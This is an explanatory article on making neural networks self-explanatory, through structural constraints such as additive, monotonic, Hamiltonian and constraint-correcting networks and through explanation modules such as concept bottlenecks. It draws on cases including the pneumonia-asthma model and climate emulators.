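# Self-explanatory neural networks: structural constraints and built-in explanation modules

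## What are the two ways to make a neural network explain itself?

A self-explanatory neural network is one whose design gives people some account of how it reaches its predictions, without help from a separate program. Engineers build such networks in two ways. The first is a structural constraint, which restricts the network's form so that part of its computation has a known meaning or obeys a known rule. The second is an explanation module, a part that produces an explanation of each prediction and usually trains together with the part that predicts. Both are meant to give people who have to act on a prediction, such as doctors or judges, some way to check it.

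### What a deep network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might take a patient's age, temperature and blood values and output a probability of death. Layers of small units called neurons sit between the input and the output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The results feed the next layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) defines a deep network as one with at least two of these intermediate layers.

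Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training program measures the error $E$ of the network's predictions on examples with known answers, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times and keeps the resulting weights. Nothing in the procedure ties a neuron to an idea a person would recognise.

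A person can inspect every weight in a neural network and still not know why it made a prediction. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) points out that writing out the full chain of functions behind a prediction would explain it, but not in a way a human could use. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) makes the same point about doctors, because diagnostic models often contain millions of parameters, far more than anyone can hold in mind. Language models perform billions of computations per word, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes the strategies encoded in them as inscrutable even to the developers.

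### Explaining afterwards or building the explanation in

The most common remedy is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a network that is already trained and fixed. One well-known method, LIME, takes an input, such as a sentence, and blanks out different combinations of its words. It records the network's output each time and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression's coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and it does not change the network's predictions.

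Building the explanation in means changing the network, and two definitions describe what to change. The first comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (final version 2019). She defines an interpretable model as one that is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of its domain. Such knowledge includes monotonicity (the output may only rise as a certain input rises), additivity (the output is a sum of separate contributions), causality and the laws of physics. She doubts that one definition can serve every field, and she allows for degrees of interpretability. These range from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to models that only have to increase with one of their inputs, so a network can meet the definition and still be mostly opaque.

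Camburu instead defines a self-explanatory model as one that contains a predictor, which does the task, and an explanation generator, which explains what the predictor did. The explanation may be a few highlighted words or a sentence in English. Some generators learn from explanations that people wrote, while others learn only from the correct answers to the task. Because the two parts are generally trained together, the generator influences what the predictor learns, which no post-hoc method can do.

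The important difference is that a structural constraint lets a person read part of the computation itself, while an explanation module gives them an additional output that may or may not describe the computation.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. La Rosa applies "self-explanatory" to networks that compare inputs with stored examples and to networks with constraint-based layers, neither of which needs a generator in Camburu's sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts both routes under "self-interpretable", along with the self-explaining neural networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, and lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. Readers usually have to look at the architecture to tell which route a paper uses.

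### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) But a less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

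The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to keep asthmatics out of hospital would deny them the care that had kept them alive. The problem didn't show up in accuracy scores because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data.

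A reader would see almost none of this in an unconstrained network, where a patient's features go in and a probability comes out. The project's researchers inferred that their neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based model had. Someone who already suspected asthma could change that one entry and watch the output move, but it is hard to know what to suspect. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma feature. The team rejected the networks anyway because it could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression instead.

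For the structural constraint there is an actual experiment. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model restricted to this form:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

$E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death and $g$ converts it to log-odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. The whole model consists of 56 graphs. Its curves are built from small decision trees, so it is not a neural network, but the neural additive models in the survey by Ji and colleagues also have an additive structure.

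The second graph shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 (an invented number). The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% chance of death, so an otherwise average patient with asthma would score −2.7, or about 6%. A doctor who objects can set the graph to zero or redraw it to slope upward. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two similarly suspect patterns that the 1990s project had missed. The model was no less accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard black-box method.

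The constrained model still learned the asthma pattern, but the constraint made it possible for a doctor to find it. As Caruana and colleagues stress, the curves show correlations. Adding or removing a related feature and retraining the model would change the shape of some curves. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on that care.

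The study included no explanation module, so these examples are hypothetical. A module might highlight the three entries that mattered most to a prediction of low risk, and for one patient these might be an age of 45, a normal breathing rate and asthma. One doctor might wonder why asthma is on the list. Another might assume that asthma raised the predicted risk and the other two outweighed it, because a highlight doesn't show whether an entry raised or lowered the risk. If the module instead learned to write sentences from doctors' notes, it would probably produce something like "low risk: young, breathing normally", because doctors do not write that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Leaving out asthma would hide the flaw. With either module, the reader sees one patient at a time and would have to compare many explanations to notice a pattern.

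### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

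The note about the young patient who breathes normally is plausible, but it is unfaithful if asthma drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg use a similar example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations. This training rewards the generator for resembling those explanations, but does not guarantee that its output reflects the model's reasoning. The asthma graph is faithful but implausible, because it shows exactly what the additive model computes, yet no doctor would accept it as a reason to send someone home. This implausibility was useful as a warning, and training a module to sound convincing would tend to remove such warnings.

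Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should test whether a model with built-in explanations is "inherently interpretable" rather than assume it. Their cautionary example is attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words of an input. Some researchers took these weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### The case against explaining black boxes, and the reply

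Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation on principle. An explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Any less faithful explanation is wrong in some cases. For example, one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its user cannot tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release, using age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the available data, so a post-hoc method could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the false explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black".

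*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a formal version of the first half of this argument. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. If an explanation $g$ has $K(g) < K(f)$, then $g$ and $f$ must differ on some input, because two functions that agree on every input are the same function and have the same shortest program. This shows that the explanation is wrong somewhere, but not that the error is large or affects inputs anyone cares about. Rao also shows that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be much simpler than the model and still accurate there, which is roughly what LIME attempts. The argument is therefore strong against a simple stand-in for the whole model but much weaker against an explanation of one prediction.

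Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating the model, just as people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgments. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and co-authors in which radiologists using an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it also showed them saliency masks, which are overlays marking the influential parts of an image. This benefit does not show that the masks are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this map even though it would always misdescribe the model.

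The more practical reason to use post-hoc methods is accuracy. If an explanation generator makes a network significantly worse at its task, Camburu notes, one may prefer to train the plain network and explain it afterwards. The same reasoning applies if a structural constraint makes the network worse. But Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule, and reports that algorithms differed by at most 1% in her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid.

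For tabular data, the evidence mostly favours her. *XNNTab* (2025) compares an interpretable neural network with black-box models on seven tabular datasets, using macro F1, a score that averages performance over the classes. On one dataset the interpretable network scored 0.878, well below the 0.942 of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. But an ordinary neural network scored only 0.870 there, and it did not beat the interpretable one by more than 0.001 on any of the seven. The loss therefore came from using a neural network, and almost none of it from making the network interpretable. Interpretability may still lengthen training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

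These results are a weaker guide to images and text. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests the gap may be larger where the data have many dimensions or the patterns are subtle. Explanation modules do not always reduce accuracy. Camburu cites one that did not hurt performance in judging the sentiment of reviews, and another, trained on human explanations, that improved a network's answers to commonsense questions.

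## What does a network gain from built-in physical laws and shape rules?

Some structural constraints come from physics, such as the rule that the energy leaving a system must equal the energy entering it. Others only restrict the shape of the relationship between inputs and outputs, for example by making the output a sum of separate curves. All of them rule out functions that an unconstrained network could learn, but only some help a person follow how the network made a particular prediction.

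### Additive networks

The pneumonia model in the previous section drew its curves with decision trees. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, drew them with small neural networks instead, one for each input:

$$f(x) = \beta + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_K(x_K)$$

The network $g_1$ receives only the first input, $g_2$ only the second, and so on. Training adjusts all the networks together. For a yes-or-no question, the sum is a log-odds score, as in the pneumonia model.

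Each $g_i$ may contain thousands of weights that nobody can interpret, but this matters little because $g_i$ has a single input. A program can run it over that input's whole range and plot the result. These plots are what Agarwal and colleagues call "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction", so they are faithful in the same way as the asthma graph. The team also shifts every curve to average zero over the training data, so a positive contribution means that the input raises the prediction relative to the average.

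This is how the additive networks compared with less and more flexible models:

| Dataset | Linear or logistic regression | Additive network | Unconstrained network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care (higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
| Credit card fraud (higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| California house prices (lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.532 |
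| Credit scores (lower is better) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 | 3.345 |

The first two rows give the area under the precision-recall curve and the last two give the root-mean-square error. The additive network performed almost as well as an unconstrained network on the two classification tasks, but its error on house prices was 14% higher.

Location probably explains part of that gap. The learned longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, which makes sense, but small towns hundreds of kilometres north of San Francisco share its longitude. Adding a latitude curve to a longitude curve cannot represent prices that are high only at a particular combination of the two.

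The usual fix is to add pair terms $g_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ like those in the pneumonia model, each of which a reader can inspect as a heat map. But the 46 features of the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs. According to *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), training becomes intractable when such models use two-input networks on data with many features. The paper adds a layer that learns during training which features to keep. The resulting models perform as well as or better than other leading additive models, but a reader still has to inspect the remaining heat maps.

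Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose two inputs always have the same value in the training data. For any function $h$,

$$\big(g_1(x_1) + h(x_1)\big) + \big(g_2(x_2) - h(x_2)\big) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) \quad \text{when } x_1 = x_2$$

so the data cannot distinguish the original pair of curves from the altered pair. One curve might climb steeply while the other falls steeply, even though the two inputs together have a mild effect. A doctor who looked at only one of them would get the wrong idea. Correlations in real data are looser, so the curves have less freedom to trade off against each other, but they still have some. This is why removing a related feature can change a curve's shape, as Caruana and colleagues warned.

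Even without correlated inputs, curves of different shapes may fit the data equally well. On the intensive-care data, Agarwal and colleagues trained one version of their model with standard neurons and another with neurons designed to fit sudden jumps. The second produced much more jagged curves, yet both scored about 0.829. Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, but a doctor could draw different medical conclusions from the two sets. As a partial safeguard, the team's plots overlay the curves of several separately trained networks and shade the regions with many patients, so a reader can see where the curves disagree or have little data behind them.

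### Stacked curves

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network also consists of one-input curves, but it stacks them in layers. With two layers it has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_q \Phi_q\Big(\sum_p \varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

Every connection carries a learned curve and every node only adds. The name comes from a theorem of the 1950s by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that a formula of this kind can represent any continuous function of $n$ inputs on a bounded region, using $2n+1$ outer curves. Unlike an additive network, then, this design can capture interactions without separate pair terms. Take multiplication:

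$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The inner curves are four straight lines and the outer curves are two parabolas. A patient reader could tell from these six plots that the function is a product.

This works much less well for larger networks. An additive network for the pneumonia data would have 46 curves. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with 46 inputs, ten nodes in the middle and one output has 470, and one with the 93 middle nodes of the theorem has 4,371. Pruning can remove many of them, but the number of plots is only part of the difficulty. The slope of the output with respect to one input is

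$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_q \Phi_q'(s_q)\, \varphi_{q,p}'(x_p)$$

where $s_q$ is the sum arriving at node $q$, which depends on all the inputs. A rising inner curve can therefore lower the prediction for one patient and raise it for another. Every curve remains easy to plot at any size, but no inner curve has a meaning by itself. The readability of an additive network comes from having nothing after the sum except a fixed conversion, and stacking gives that up.

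### Monotonic networks

A lender may want to be certain that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\, \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ji} x_i\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma'(\cdot)\, w_{ji}$$

The function $\sigma$ inside each neuron usually doesn't decrease anywhere, so $\sigma'$ is never negative. If all the output weights $v_j$ and all the weights on income are zero or more, every term in the slope for income is too, and the score cannot fall as income rises. A designer can keep these weights positive by training an unrestricted number $u$ for each one and using $e^u$ as the weight. The weights on other inputs can have either sign.

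The restriction can exclude too much. With the popular choice $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, such a network can only produce curves that stay straight or get steeper as income rises, so it could not learn that an extra thousand dollars matters less to someone who is already rich. Designers avoid this by including neurons whose response levels off.

A lattice is another way to get the same guarantee. It stores output values at the corners of a grid and interpolates between them. For two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the lattice has four corner values $\theta$, and

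$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = (1 - x_2)(\theta_{10} - \theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11} - \theta_{01})$$

The output never falls as $x_1$ increases if $\theta_{10} \geq \theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11} \geq \theta_{01}$, so training only has to enforce these comparisons between neighbouring corners. But the number of corners doubles with each input, and 46 inputs would need about 70 trillion. Practical designs therefore combine many lattices with a few inputs each.

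Either way, the guarantee covers only applicants who differ solely in income. An applicant who scores 640 learns that a higher income would not have hurt, but not how much it would have helped or what kept the score down. People with different incomes usually differ in other ways too, and the guarantee doesn't cover those comparisons. A monotonic fix for the asthma problem would have the same weakness. A designer could forbid asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but if the data also recorded inhaler prescriptions, the network could learn nearly the same pattern from those.

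### Hamiltonian networks

In physics, a Hamiltonian is a function $H(q, p)$ that gives a system's energy from its position $q$ and momentum $p$. It also determines how the system moves:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output $H$ instead of the motion. A program differentiates this single number to get the predicted motion, and training compares that with the observed motion. The chain rule then keeps $H$ constant along any predicted path:

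$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

No training data are needed for this to hold. It follows from the way the program computes the motion, up to small numerical errors.

On a simulated spring without friction, the Hamiltonian network and an ordinary network predicted momentary changes about equally well, with test losses of 0.036 and 0.037. Over long simulations, the ordinary network's small errors accumulated, and its mean squared error in energy reached 0.170, against 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian network. On a real pendulum, friction drains energy, so the built-in conservation law was slightly wrong. The Hamiltonian network still had the lower energy error, but its test loss was almost three times as high (0.0060 against 0.0022). A network that must conserve a quantity cannot represent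 a pendulum slowing down unless its designers model friction separately.

In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether conserving energy explains the better predictions, as these results suggest, and concluded that it does not. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, networks that output a system's rate of change directly, on simulated pendulums and springs whose energy is exactly constant.

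A Hamiltonian network conserves its own learned $H$, which need not equal the true energy. Training only compares the slopes of $H$ with observed motion, and the difference between two functions can grow large even if their slopes are similar everywhere. Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian models violated true energy conservation just as much as other models with equally accurate trajectories. They then added a penalty that pushed ordinary neural ODEs towards Hamiltonian structure without making them compute $H$, but this brought no real improvement on long simulations.

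A much simpler change did help. The team built into an ordinary neural ODE the rule that position changes at the rate given by velocity, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. This closed most of the gap. The remaining difference appeared in systems described by joint angles, where the formula for energy is much shorter than the formula for acceleration and so presumably easier to learn. With friction added, the simple version matched a Hamiltonian network that had extra friction terms, while using a fraction of its parameters.

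So a constraint can improve a network for a different reason than the one its designers give. This also matters for explanation, since "it predicts well because it conserves energy" would have been a plausible but unfaithful account of these models.

Some Hamiltonian networks have parts a physicist can read. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that if one part computes kinetic energy, another computes potential energy, and nothing mixes them, a user can recover and interpret each one. For a single pendulum, the potential energy is a curve over one input, much like a curve in an additive network. These parts are readable because they are separate, and conserving energy would not be enough to make them so.

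### Correcting the output or penalising violations

Suppose a network predicts two energy flows that must add up to 100, but its raw outputs, 62 and 45, add up to 107. A correction layer subtracts half the excess, 3.5, from each and outputs 58.5 and 41.5.

Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, derive the general formula. If the inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ must satisfy $Ax + By = b$, the layer replaces the raw output $\hat{y}$ with

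$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - B^T (BB^T)^{-1} (Ax + B\hat{y} - b)$$

The last bracket is the amount of the violation. In the example, it is 7, $B$ is the row $(1\;\;1)$ and $BB^T$ is 2, so the correction to each flow is 3.5. The result is the point closest to the raw output among those that obey the rule.

The total is now right, but nothing shows that either flow is right. If the true flows are 70 and 30, the correction improves the second prediction, from 15 too high to 11.5 too high, but worsens the first, from 8 too low to 11.5 too low. The combined squared error still falls, from 289 to 264.5. By Pythagoras' theorem, the correction can never increase this error as long as the true values obey the rule, so it is worth making. But the layer splits the correction equally for geometric reasons unrelated to the flows. The only available explanation for the first flow's value of 58.5 is that an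 ordinary opaque network produced 62 and the layer subtracted 3.5.

A designer can also have the network predict some outputs and calculate the rest from the physical laws. In the example, it would predict 62 and set the other flow to 38. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) describes a network built this way to simulate clouds and convection in a climate model. The trainable layers computed 214 outputs, and fixed layers then solved the equations for four conservation laws (for energy, water and two kinds of radiation) to get the last four. The network's mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's, and its outputs satisfied the laws to about a billionth of a percent.

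The calculated outputs had systematically larger errors, though, because errors in the other terms of the balance carry over into them. Giving these outputs more weight during training removed the pattern. Beucler and colleagues add that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far from the training data, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate.

Both designs impose a hard constraint. A physics-informed neural network usually has a soft one, a penalty in the quantity that training minimises:

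$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times (\text{violation})^2$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$, and nothing forces the violation to zero. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) reports that a climate model blending a penalised network with a conventional convection scheme violated energy conservation less than a network trained without penalties, but still violated it.

Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on a simulated chemical plant with one mass-balance rule. The unconstrained network had an error of 1.04 (in thousandths of the scaled units), the penalised network 4.20, and the network with a correction layer 0.77. The correction layer kept violations near $10^{-7}$, compared with about $10^{-3}$ for the other two networks. Adding the same correction only after training lowered the error slightly, to 1.02. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from training with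 the layer in place, which also improved outputs that the rule didn't involve.

The penalised network's poor score may be due more to a badly chosen $\lambda$ than to a flaw in penalties. *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning* (Pavšek, Rittig and Mitsos, 2026) recommends a method that automatically adjusts the balance between data and physics during training. In its tests on the Clapeyron equation, a law about how substances evaporate, hard constraints could match the accuracy of soft ones while satisfying the equation 12 orders of magnitude more closely, but they required an architecture tailored to that one law. The review *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) suggests trying hard constraints first, and using soft ones where a rule need not hold strictly or a hard version is too difficult to build or train.

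Everything so far assumes that the rule is true of the data. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) includes an example where the data break the rule. The network has to learn $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 1 and 2 while obeying $y \leq x$. At $x = 2$, the right answer is 4, but the rule allows at most 2. The constrained network obeyed the rule to within a billionth and had a mean squared error of 0.99, against 0.03 for an unconstrained network. No function that obeys the rule can do much better, because the lowest possible mean squared error over the whole range is about 1.03.

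The same thing can happen less visibly in engineering. Iftakher and colleagues simulated a distillation column and imposed four linear rules that the data satisfied almost perfectly. The hard constraint cut the mean squared error by 23%. When they imposed six rules, some of them nonlinear, the error was 0.11, while an unconstrained network's was below 0.0000001. The unconstrained network reproduced the data almost exactly but violated the rules by 0.24 on average, so the data must not have satisfied the rules as written. If adding a "law" greatly reduces accuracy, it makes sense to check the law, the data and the units.

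### When a correct total hides a worsening network

The correction layer in the example subtracts any excess equally from the two flows, so raw outputs of 162 and 145 become 58.5 and 41.5, just as 62 and 45 do. If training compares only the corrected flows with the data, it does not favor 62 and 45 over the absurd values.

Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, ran into this problem with a network that simulates the global atmosphere. Their corrector multiplies all predicted rain and snow by one factor, so that the world's water budget balances. If $P$ is the raw precipitation map and $Q$ is the required total, the corrector computes

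$$C(P) = Q\,\frac{P}{\text{total of } P}$$

Doubling $P$ doubles the denominator too and leaves the result unchanged.

Over 18 rounds of training, the raw global precipitation went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low, and the correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. Throughout, the water budget balanced to machine precision and the error in the corrected total shrank from 1.7% to 0.5%, so the model passed the usual check. Chapman and colleagues then trained on the raw output, penalised its imbalance, and applied the corrector only to the final result. The required correction dropped below 1% within one round. In a separate test, either change to the training alone stopped the drift.

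They did not show that the corrected forecasts got worse. But a global factor cannot repair regional errors, and someone relying on the balanced budget would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Another emulator, in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), balances the planet's energy by adding one constant to the temperature everywhere. Even if the imbalance arose over one ocean, the correction would shift the temperature in every other region.

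Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, measured how much networks come to depend on such layers. They fine-tuned copies of ACE2, a climate emulator with a precipitation corrector of the same form, with or without the correction, then switched it off in all of them during forecasting. After 24 hours, the copies trained with correction had 60% higher precipitation errors than the others. After 72 hours, the difference was 7%. The team had predicted that the gap would grow with time, but at 10 and 30 days the copies trained with correction had errors 13% and 16% lower than the others.

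The reversal at 10 days is hard to interpret because that pilot used only three training runs and the reversal held for precipitation but not for temperature or air pressure patterns. A larger experiment with nine runs gives firmer support for the remedy. When Zhang and colleagues also trained on the raw precipitation, the 72-hour disadvantage of 4.9% became an advantage of 4.4%. The corrector still has a benefit, since in another test it eliminated the negative precipitation that the emulator otherwise predicted 33% of the time.

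### Unrolled algorithms

The last kind of constraint applies to the procedure instead of the result. Engineers already have step-by-step algorithms for many problems, and an unrolled network turns each step into a layer. The review *Interpretable neural networks* traces the idea to work by Gregor and LeCun in 2010 on sparse coding, which means describing a signal $x$ as a mixture of a few patterns from a dictionary $D$. A standard algorithm starts with a guess $z_0$ for the amount of each pattern and repeats

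$$z_{k+1} = S\Big(z_k + \tfrac{1}{L} D^T (x - D z_k)\Big)$$

The expression $x - Dz_k$ is the part of the signal that the current mixture does not reproduce. The algorithm uses this remainder to adjust the amounts, and $L$ controls the size of the adjustment. The function $S$ then moves every amount towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, which keeps the number of components in the mixture small.

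Ten repetitions become ten layers. Training may then change the matrices and the strength of $S$ in each layer so that the network gets a good answer in fewer steps than the original algorithm. Unlike the intermediate values in an ordinary network, each $z_k$ is a draft of the answer, so a reader can compare the drafts and see at which layer a wrong pattern entered the mixture.

A proof that the original algorithm converges relies on its original matrices, so it does not automatically cover matrices that training has altered. A later draft could therefore be worse than an earlier one. A designer can keep more of the theory by training only the step size and the strength of $S$, but this leaves the network less room to improve. Knowing a layer's job also does not explain why training gave its weights particular values.

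*Interpretable neural networks* describes a related design for modeling predator and prey populations. The equation for the prey keeps an explicit term for their birth rate, which has a known meaning, while a network learns an opaque term for how encounters with predators reduce their numbers. Such designs need a theory to start from, so the review describes them as unrealistic for image classification, where nobody has a mathematical model of what makes an image show a cat.

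### Guaranteeing every output and explaining one

A guarantee covers all outputs, including those for untried inputs. This is most valuable when nobody will check each prediction. Chen and colleagues describe a factory model built from several networks, where a small violation of mass balance in one unit can grow as it passes through the others. Beucler and colleagues warn that in a long climate simulation, the energy a network creates by mistake could exceed the energy trapped by greenhouse gases. Explaining a past prediction would not prevent either problem.

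However, explaining an output means showing why the network produced that value instead of another. The rule that two flows add up to 100 allows 58.5 and 41.5, but also 70 and 30, or 99 and 1, so it cannot explain why the network produced any particular pair. An additive network's constraint explains more because it breaks each prediction into contributions, which would let a doctor find and remove the asthma effect.

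A correction layer can still give people something to check if its designers display the raw outputs, so Chapman and colleagues recommend tracking the size of the correction. If the network's two raw flows add up to 107 instead of 100, an engineer has reason to doubt both. But outputs that need no correction can still be wrong, as when the network gives 90 and 10 and the true flows are 70 and 30.

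## What happens when a network must decide through human concepts or stored examples?

Additive and monotonic networks need inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as income or asthma. Individual pixels in a photograph aren't, so a curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects a prediction wouldn't help anyone understand the prediction. For images, designers therefore constrain a layer inside the network. Some networks must describe the image in named concepts, such as wing colour, and predict from that description alone. Others must compare parts of the image with parts of stored training images. Both designs give people an intermediate step to read, but the numbers in that step may contain more information than their labels suggest.

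### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first part of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat{c}$. The second part, $f$, turns the scores into a prediction $\hat{y}$. Because $f$ never receives the image, the layer of scores is a bottleneck. A designer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty that ties each neuron to its concept.

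The team tried this on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The second was recognising 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "black wing".

Training needs examples with both the right answer $y$ and the right concepts $c$. In the independent scheme, $g$ learns to predict the concepts while $f$ learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, and the two parts meet only when the network is in use. The sequential scheme trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, so $f$ can adapt to typical errors in those scores. The joint scheme trains both parts at once and minimises

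$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the answer and $L_C$ the error in a concept. A large $\lambda$ keeps the scores close to the concept labels. A small one lets training bend the scores to suit the final answer.

| Training scheme | Knee X-rays (root-mean-square error) | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
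| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird photographs, the independent and sequential schemes made six or seven more errors per hundred than the ordinary network. Joint training, with $\lambda$ set to just 0.01, eliminated most of those extra errors.

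An ordinary network has no concept scores, so for the last entry in the table Koh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a post-hoc method that tries to predict the concepts from the network's internal values. The probe made about three times as many errors as the bottlenecks. Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the concepts, whereas $f$ can use only the concept scores.

The concepts also made the bird network rely less on backgrounds. For training, the team pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and for testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept like "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poor clue to whether the concept is present.

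### Correcting a score

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that score and run $f$ again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the dataset's own concept labels. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten scores reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were replaced, because its $f$ had learned from true concepts, but it did slightly worse than the others when none were replaced. In a joint X-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, correcting the scores slightly increased the error.

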